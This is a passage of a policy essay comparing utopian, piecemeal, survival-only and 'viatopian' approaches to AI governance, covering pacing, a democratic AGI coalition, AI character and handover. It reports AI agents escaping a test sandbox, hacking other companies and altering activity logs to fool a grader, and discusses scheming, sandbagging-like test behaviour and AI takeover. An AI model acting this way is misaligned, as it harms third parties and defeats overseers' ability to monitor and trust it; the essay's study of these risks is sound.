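The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. Someone who signs away a claim to a galaxy might make the same mistake, and if AI does all the work, they would have no chance to earn back what they lost.

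Forethought considers several protections. Parties might have to pass a test to show they understand the deal. A court or a future AI model could cancel an agreement that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, and other rules could forbid particular uses of whatever people win. Deals might also settle only who owns resources and leave open what the owners do with them.

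The cap looks the most dependable of these, since it limits the damage without anyone having to judge wisdom. Cancellation is harder to get right, because whoever loses a bet has a strong reason to say they were confused all along. Forethought accepts that no protection is perfect and that strict protections would also block good deals, so it leans towards gradually allowing the most promising ones.

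### Replies to the case for early deals

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, thinks the cancellation clause could become the whole deal. If people can build a system that reliably recognises unwise terms, they could fix only the general principles of exchange now and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly later. He suspects that truly wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper.

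His version suits viatopia well, because it secures cooperation early and leaves the details to people who know more. It also requires more trust, because two powers that agree to "share fairly" may later disagree about what is fair, and by then one of them may be strong enough to impose its interpretation. Guaranteeing each side a fixed minimum share, and leaving everything above it open to interpretation, would reduce that risk.

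A commenter called OscarD goes further, proposing that the United States and China build one superintelligence together. He worries that two rival powers spreading through space would fight, threaten each other and waste resources. Both countries would either have influence inside the system, like delegates in a moral parliament, or agree on how it should reflect and then let it decide. Each side might accept this because each expects honest reflection to favour its own ideals. A joint system would solve the enforcement problem, but any flaw in its values would affect everything, and there would be no second power to offer an alternative.

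Michael Dickens objected to the order of these agreements. If the two countries are willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, he would much prefer that they first agree not to build it until there is a broad consensus that people know how to do so safely. They could agree later on what it should do. He has a good point, since an agreement to divide the future is of no use to either country if neither survives.

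The two aims conflict less than his reply suggests. A halt would probably also preserve the uncertainty that makes sharing attractive, as long as neither side secretly used the time to get ahead. And a country that is sure of its share has less reason to cheat on a halt. *Law-Following AI 3* had already suggested linking the two by having leading nations agree not to race and split the economic gains.

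### Staying provisional for ever

The commenter who asked for a viatopia "all the way down" feared that a society might commit itself to a vision that seemed magnificent but was narrow, and that its people would be unable to notice. Johar's *Civilizational Optionality* reaches a similar position by a different argument, and makes preserving and expanding options the aim, ahead of mere survival or stability.

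For MacAskill, by contrast, options matter mostly because somebody may use them. A galaxy that people never use makes nobody's life better, and more galaxies move out of reach with every year of waiting. Keeping options open permanently would also leave society exposed to the risk that someone locks it into a bad future. If that risk were 0.1% per century, the chance of it happening within 1,000 centuries would be about 63%.

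Some benefits depend on a decision being final. For example, groups with different values can't trade galaxies if either may reopen the bargain whenever opinion changes. A digital mind would never be secure if every generation reviewed its right to exist.

A society could avoid much of this drawback by treating its idea of the good as provisional and some promises and protections as settled. It could also act on its best guess in one region and wait to see the results before acting elsewhere. Keeping the question open on any larger scale would mean stopping later generations who wanted to settle it, even if they had excellent reasons. A rule that nobody may ever settle the question would deny them an option that might be the best one.

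## Testing AI governance decisions against the target

Simon asked MacAskill where people aiming for viatopia would act differently from people pursuing piecemeal reform. This question matters most for decisions that people face now. If both approaches always led to the same choices, the new target would be unnecessary.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a utopian might train an AI to be a classical utilitarian, or to hold some other favourite moral view, and then hand the world over to it. A protopian might look at how many people die each year and want advanced AI as soon as possible, though MacAskill called this verdict "very rough". Someone aiming for viatopia would refuse the handover, and would accept a longer wait for cures in return for a lower risk of locking in a bad future.

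Much of AI policy follows a fourth approach, which is to reduce the chance of extinction or a similar disaster and leave everything else to the survivors. The table applies all four approaches to four AI governance decisions. Only some of the entries come from MacAskill. The others are inferred from each approach's aims, and supporters of that approach might dispute them.

| Decision | Utopian | Piecemeal | Survival-only | Viatopian |
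|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast to develop AI | As fast as supporters of the ideal can go and stay in control | Fast where AI cures disease, slow where it has already done harm | As slowly as it takes to lower the risk of catastrophe | Slow down once AI starts to automate AI research, and use the time to prepare |
| Who should build superintelligence | Whoever shares the ideal | Companies, under rules that governments adjust as problems appear | Whoever can best prevent races and theft, even one country | A coalition of democracies rather than one country |
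| What character AI should have | Devotion to the ideal | Ordinary helpfulness, with repairs as users find faults | Obedience, so that people can always correct it or switch it off | Broad concern for others, without a single moral theory |
| Whether to hand over major decisions | Yes, to an AI with the right values | One task at a time, where people can check and reverse the result | Only if AI is less likely than people to cause a catastrophe | Wide use of AI advice, while people keep the lasting decisions for now |

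The four approaches support some of the same measures. All of them give people a reason to stop thieves from copying a powerful AI system, for example, because a thief could wreck anyone's plan. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill's short list of priorities, noticed that his concern for the quality of the future led back to peace, democracy and good government, which most people already favoured. The commenter found this welcome but "perhaps suspicious". Another commenter replied that people disagree much more about what they want from the future than about what they want to avoid.

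### The 2026 argument about pace

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

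In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and asked for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". One of his advisers, David Sacks, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace themselves and could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

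Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main parts: risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models, government power to block unsafe ones, independent evaluators inside the companies, and minimum safety standards that companies must meet before going further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one. He said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because AI would bring great benefits.

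Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said Amodei's waiting periods would do nothing to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that scientists can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so government approval could make a dangerous project look safe. Will Fithian, a statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wanted companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated with China, so that society could "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". His argument is close to a viatopian case for a halt, since he wanted time for public deliberation as well as for safety.

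#### MacAskill's view on pausing

MacAskill's position on a pause depends on its timing. He told 80,000 Hours that he firmly supports slowing down, or even stopping and starting, once AI systems are doing AI research, when progress would be fastest and perhaps most dangerous. Researchers could then use AI to help them study the last systems before the most dangerous ones, and governments would be more alert to the risk.

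He opposed a pause in training "now", which he thought could do active harm. He found the few leading companies surprisingly sensible, and if they stopped, less careful competitors would catch up. Everyone could also keep buying chips during a pause, and if somebody later broke it, AI research could accelerate faster than it would have without the pause. He therefore wanted better algorithms sooner, while there are fewer chips to run them on. He thought limits on computing power were more promising than limits on training, though countries could still prepare by building chip factories and power stations.

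That interview was recorded on 6 February (Wiblin 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). By November, Amodei was proposing rules for models that help build their successors, and Alexander Wang of Meta was warning that forthcoming models could automate AI research. If that period has begun, MacAskill's argument supports slowing down now. His worry about competitors still applies to a slowdown by a few American companies. It applies less to Fithian's plan, if China agrees and each side can check on the other.

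MacAskill is moderately hopeful about such cooperation in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a survey of possible actions. The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to race whatever the other does. But they would face it repeatedly, and each would probably find out if the other sped up. Political leaders also have a lot to lose in an economy that doubles every six months. MacAskill suggests the two countries could start by limiting something visible, such as how many power stations they build each year. A leading country could also slow down alone by keeping people involved in research decisions, or by not letting companies pool their chips, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

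By late 2026, three of the four approaches favoured slowing AI development somewhat. AI agents had already broken into companies, so even a piecemeal reformer had an existing harm to fix. The approaches differ on when to speed up again. A piecemeal reformer would speed up once engineers had fixed the known faults, and someone concerned only with survival would wait until catastrophe was unlikely. Someone aiming for viatopia would also ask whether one company or government was about to gain control of everyone else.

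#### Whether a positive vision gets in the way

Tristan Katz objected to the emphasis of MacAskill's essay. He compared it to describing a good nuclear future just before the invention of the bomb, when many people still didn't know the dangers. He said such a description should come with a clear statement that the best course was to delay the technology. Jonas Hallgren replied that this assumes delay is possible, and that if somebody was going to develop nuclear power anyway, it made sense to plan for a good outcome.

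Amodei's essay gives Katz some support, because it cites the benefits of AI as one reason to reject a pause. Picturing cured diseases makes every month of delay look harmful. Viatopia is harder to use as an argument against delay than a list of future inventions, since its main goods are the ability to avoid disaster and to choose well, and people may need time to acquire both. Still, a company could call its product a step towards viatopia without mentioning that viatopia may require delay. Anyone who uses the word in public could guard against this by saying what would make them stop.

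### A fast plan and a slow plan

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fast plan has an 80% chance of survival and a Flourishing of 20%, which gives it 16% of the best feasible value. A slow plan has an 85% chance of survival and a Flourishing of 24%, which gives it 20.4%. If the slow plan improved only survival, it would reach 17%. Only 1 point of its 4.4-point gain therefore comes from greater safety, and the other 3.4 depend on people using the extra time well.

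Neither plan reaches 50%, so neither produces a viatopia, and the definition gives no way to rank them. The choice has to depend on expected value, which is higher for the slow plan.

The delay itself might reduce Flourishing, for example if an authority created to enforce it refused to give up its powers afterwards. If Flourishing under the slow plan fell below about 18.8%, the fast plan would score higher despite its greater risk. Someone who looked only at survival would still choose the slow plan even if its Flourishing were 10%, when it would score 8.5%, about half as much as the fast plan.

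A piecemeal reformer would object that both scores leave out the people who die waiting. If the slow plan delayed a cure by three years, and the cure would save a million people a year, three million would die. Those deaths barely change the expected value of the whole future. It is better to report them separately than only as part of that value, particularly since nobody can really tell a Flourishing of 20% from one of 24%.

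### One country or a coalition of democracies

The choice of who builds superintelligence could decide who governs the world. In Forethought's account, the builder has to decide whom or what the superintelligence will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. If superintelligence soon did more than 99% of the work in the economy, that board could become something like a world government, even if nobody planned it.

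Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Countries that stayed outside but agreed not to train such models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did not agree would lose all trade in AI.

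The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, since everyone else together would have only 48% of the votes, but so could any four of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and all the founding governments would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that no country could take the complete set.

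#### Why several countries might be safer

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to all do so. As an illustration, if each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, that would be the risk if one of them built superintelligence alone. The chance that most of the five became authoritarian would be about 6%, and the chance that all of them did would be about 0.03%.

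Two things weaken this argument. The same AI tools would tempt leaders everywhere, so the risks would probably rise together. The votes are also unequal, so if the United States became authoritarian, it would still control every ordinary decision. The other members' protection would then depend on which decisions count as major. The kill switches are meant to help, but if one government could use them alone, it might threaten to shut the project down to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

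The essay *How to Make the Future Better* also contains an argument for a single decision-maker. Suppose a good future requires the right answers to five separate questions. If five independent groups each have a 70% chance of answering their own question correctly, the chance that all five do so is about 17%. One leader with a 60% chance of getting everything right would do worse on each question but much better overall. MacAskill replies that people are bad at identifying responsible leaders, especially when judging themselves, and that trying to seize a larger share of power provokes resistance. His preference for a coalition therefore depends on doubts about the leader as well as on these probabilities.

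#### Objections to the coalition

Forethought admits that the membership would be unjust to most of the world's population, and that an international project could be bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so superintelligence might arrive sooner. MacAskill would gladly accept that in exchange for a lead that allowed the project to stop and start, but someone who wants a halt probably wouldn't.

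Rob Wiblin told MacAskill that some people online had called the plan dystopian because it requires its members to get rid of every competitor. MacAskill agreed that the tension was "huge". In the 2025 essay, he had said that caring about the quality of the future makes plans for a single project look worse. The 2026 proposal tentatively ranks the coalition first among the feasible options. MacAskill told Wiblin that he held a strong view only that a coalition would be better than a US-only project, and that he felt "agnostic and confused" about whether it would be better than private companies under regulation.

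Under both the survival-only and viatopian approaches, having fewer racers is good because it makes slowing down easier. But if a US-only project would have better security or a bigger lead, that would be enough for someone interested only in survival to prefer it, though not for someone aiming for viatopia. A follower of Popper would distrust both the US-only and coalition projects as blueprints for an untried institution, but might like that the coalition treaty makes its first arrangement temporary. Members would have to negotiate a final one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat also began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join, and Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. But five years after AGI could be far too late to renegotiate if one member had already become strong enough to dictate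 the new terms.

### What character AI systems should have

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares AI companies to employers who choose humanity's entire future workforce. In one of its examples, a member of a doomsday cult orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to make a biological weapon, and an AI that manages deliveries notices the pattern. The AI raises the alarm if its makers trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if they trained it only to do its job.

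Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for the second kind. It points out that we admire a lorry driver who stops to help after a crash, even though the delivery will be late. MacAskill wants AI to have broad aims rather than a particular moral theory. He also cares about rare cases in which one answer could matter enormously, such as when a leader asks for help with a coup or a researcher asks an AI to train its successor.

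#### The case for obedience

Someone interested only in survival may prefer a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. In its purest form, it would have no aims beyond following instructions, so it would have no reason of its own to seize power, and any sign of scheming would be a clear warning. If engineers instead give an AI good causes to pursue, they may struggle to tell whether it is deceiving them for one of those causes or for a hidden purpose. Wiblin said that Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, strongly favours the corrigible approach. On this view, almost any goal could lead an AI to seek power.

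MacAskill called this "a great argument" but wasn't sure whether it works. AI systems learn from text written by people with goals, so a system designed without goals may pick some up anyway, and nobody would have chosen them. A character who obeys every order may also resemble a psychopath. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it became malicious in unrelated ways, apparently because those kinds of behaviour go together in human writing. Training for pure obedience might have similar side effects, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

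Training for virtue might not work either. A commenter on *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* had run small simulations and suspected that ordinary training produces general niceness, but good citizenship requires knowing when to cooperate and when to object. The commenter admitted that the runs were short and the evidence was far from robust. An AI that was only nice might report the cult's orders but still help a general carry out a coup if he was charming.

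One compromise is to give AI systems different characters for different uses. Those that design their successors inside a company could be purely obedient, while those that advise the public could have wider concerns. But an executive planning a coup would also want a perfectly obedient system inside the company. MacAskill would therefore have the company log every conversation with these systems and, ideally, let anyone at the company read the logs.

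#### AI systems that would rather make a deal

MacAskill also wants AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system with bad aims would prefer a modest, guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. An AI that valued every dollar equally, and had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth $1,000 trillion, would give up the attempt only for more than $500 trillion.

A little caution reduces that price enormously. Suppose an AI's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it already owns, and it is indifferent between a certain $1 billion and an even chance of $2.1 billion. Under the mathematical form MacAskill prefers, it would choose a certain $8 billion over an even chance of owning the entire world economy. It could still run a large company without being noticeably timid.

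The AI would have to believe that people would pay, but it can't sue them and may suspect that the offer is only a test. MacAskill suggests setting up a separate foundation, with well-known trustees, for the legal purpose of honouring such deals. The plan also fails if an AI has only learned to act cautious while secretly scheming.

#### Where the verdicts differ

Forethought gives two reasons to care about an AI's values that someone interested only in survival would probably miss. If people stay in control, AI advisers with good values could improve their decisions. If AI takes over despite every precaution, its values would affect what happens next. It might leave people a flourishing society on Earth while it controlled resources outside the solar system, or it might do something horrific.

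MacAskill would like AI to want whatever is truly good and to keep looking for it, whereas a utopian would give it the values directly. His reason is that an AI with a slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning can correct itself, while one with slightly mistaken values will tend to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build an AI that keeps looking for what is good, because they want predictable products that avoid controversy, and he accepts that such an AI could be harder to control. This is probably the clearest conflict between viatopia and safety. There is little conflict over flattery or help with coups, and piecemeal repairs may be enough to deal with flattery.

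### Whether to hand major decisions to AI

In November, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Fithian complained that Wang had not said what Meta or the government should do to prevent one. Preventing a handover is harder because it may be gradual. MacAskill expects people to pass more and more of their decisions to AI over several years, as they come to trust it.

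Piecemeal reform works quite well while each step is reversible. If a city lets an AI plan its bus routes and the buses stop turning up, the council can bring back the old timetable. Taking back control of the police, the courts and the army from an AI that ran all of them would be much harder. Each transfer of control might look sensible by itself, so someone has to keep track of how much has been handed over in total. A viatopian would want to know who could reverse the whole series of steps, and a survival-only planner would ask the same question about any AI that might be dangerous.

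Refusing AI advice has risks too. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that people are more likely to rely on AI too little than too much. Governments may be slow to buy it, or officials may not have time to learn which systems to trust, and so could make huge decisions badly when better advice was available. Some people want to restrict the wide use of helpful AI because they fear that AI systems will conspire. Given the risk of relying on AI too little, MacAskill thinks such restrictions look worse when judged by their effect on the quality of the future as well as on survival.

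He proposes an agency that would rate AI models on how much they help people form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. Donors could also fund AI systems to research society's largest choices as soon as their work was good enough. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* adds that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need its help just to understand what is happening.

That makes it difficult to leave the final decision with people in any real sense. A minister who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to use the authority they formally keep. A slower pace would help, and so would concentrating human attention on the few irreversible decisions. The viatopian verdict on handover is therefore hard to carry out without some control over speed.

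### Signs that could replace the guesses

Although nobody can observe a Flourishing of 24%, people can observe signs of some conditions that ought to raise it. But anyone judged by those signs has a reason to produce them without creating the conditions.

| Sign | How someone could game it |
|---|---|
| Months between finishing a powerful model and using it to build the next | Split one large advance into several "minor updates" |
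| Independent evaluators working inside AI companies | Choose friendly evaluators, or limit what they see |
| The number of separate bodies able to stop a dangerous project | Create several bodies that all depend on one government |
| A published description of an AI's character, with evidence that it behaves accordingly | Write it vaguely, or train the AI to behave well only in tests |
| Users' beliefs becoming more accurate after AI advice | Train the AI on the test questions and ignore harder subjects |
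| New powers that lapse without a fresh vote | Make renewal automatic, or become too strong to refuse |

Speed may be the hardest to measure. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Another person quoted there likes the idea but doesn't know how to measure the speed limit. A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty because anyone can count days, but it still needs a rule for which models are powerful enough to trigger it.

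Some evaluators have ties to AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and investigated the July break-in, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that anyone has changed a result, but they give outsiders a reason to want evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay. Evaluations can also fail because the AI systems cheat. In July, OpenAI's agents altered the records of their activities to fool an automatic grader.

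An evaluator's record of difficult decisions is more informative than the fact that it has a procedure. An evaluator that has never delayed a model may be checking very safe systems, or may be checking too little. One that has delayed a profitable product has at least shown some independence. It also helps to have organizations with opposed interests, such as a rival company and a civil liberties group, read the same evidence.

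Such signs could change the comparison between the fast and slow plans. Suppose companies observed every waiting period, but governments created no new checks on power and the public learned nothing useful in the meantime. There would then be little reason to give the slow plan the higher Flourishing figure. Its score would fall from 20.4% to 17%, removing most of the argument for it.

### Who would have to agree

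No government or AI company appears to have adopted viatopia as a term or a goal. They don't need to, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. A senator might back better security for model weights to keep them from China, while someone aiming for viatopia might back it to prevent any sudden concentration of power.

Some steps need only one company's consent, as Anthropic's six-week delay did. Larger steps expose a company to competitors who don't join. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the leading companies to work together to remove the risk of catastrophe. Sacks and The American Conservative suspect that such cooperation would produce a cartel. Their worry is reasonable, since a slowdown that protected two companies from competition might reduce the danger of a race but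 also concentrate power, which a viatopian would have to count against the slowdown.

Binding rules require an act of Congress. The proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

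Public opinion is less divided. Four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These figures indicate public support for slower progress in general, but not whether the public would accept a coalition with nine founding members or AI systems that raise moral objections.

Companies may also lobby for different policies than their leaders endorse in writing. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November essay. But he said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would override some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. As a test, he proposed drafting the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

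A lasting slowdown would probably need China too. Wiblin regretted that the United States and China had no plan for stopping together if alarming evidence appeared. MacAskill agreed, and suggested that they could first track how much computing power each had. If both later decided the danger was too great, they could bring an agreed number of chips to Switzerland and destroy them. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than check what a distant data centre is training, so an agreement about hardware might be possible before either country trusted the other.
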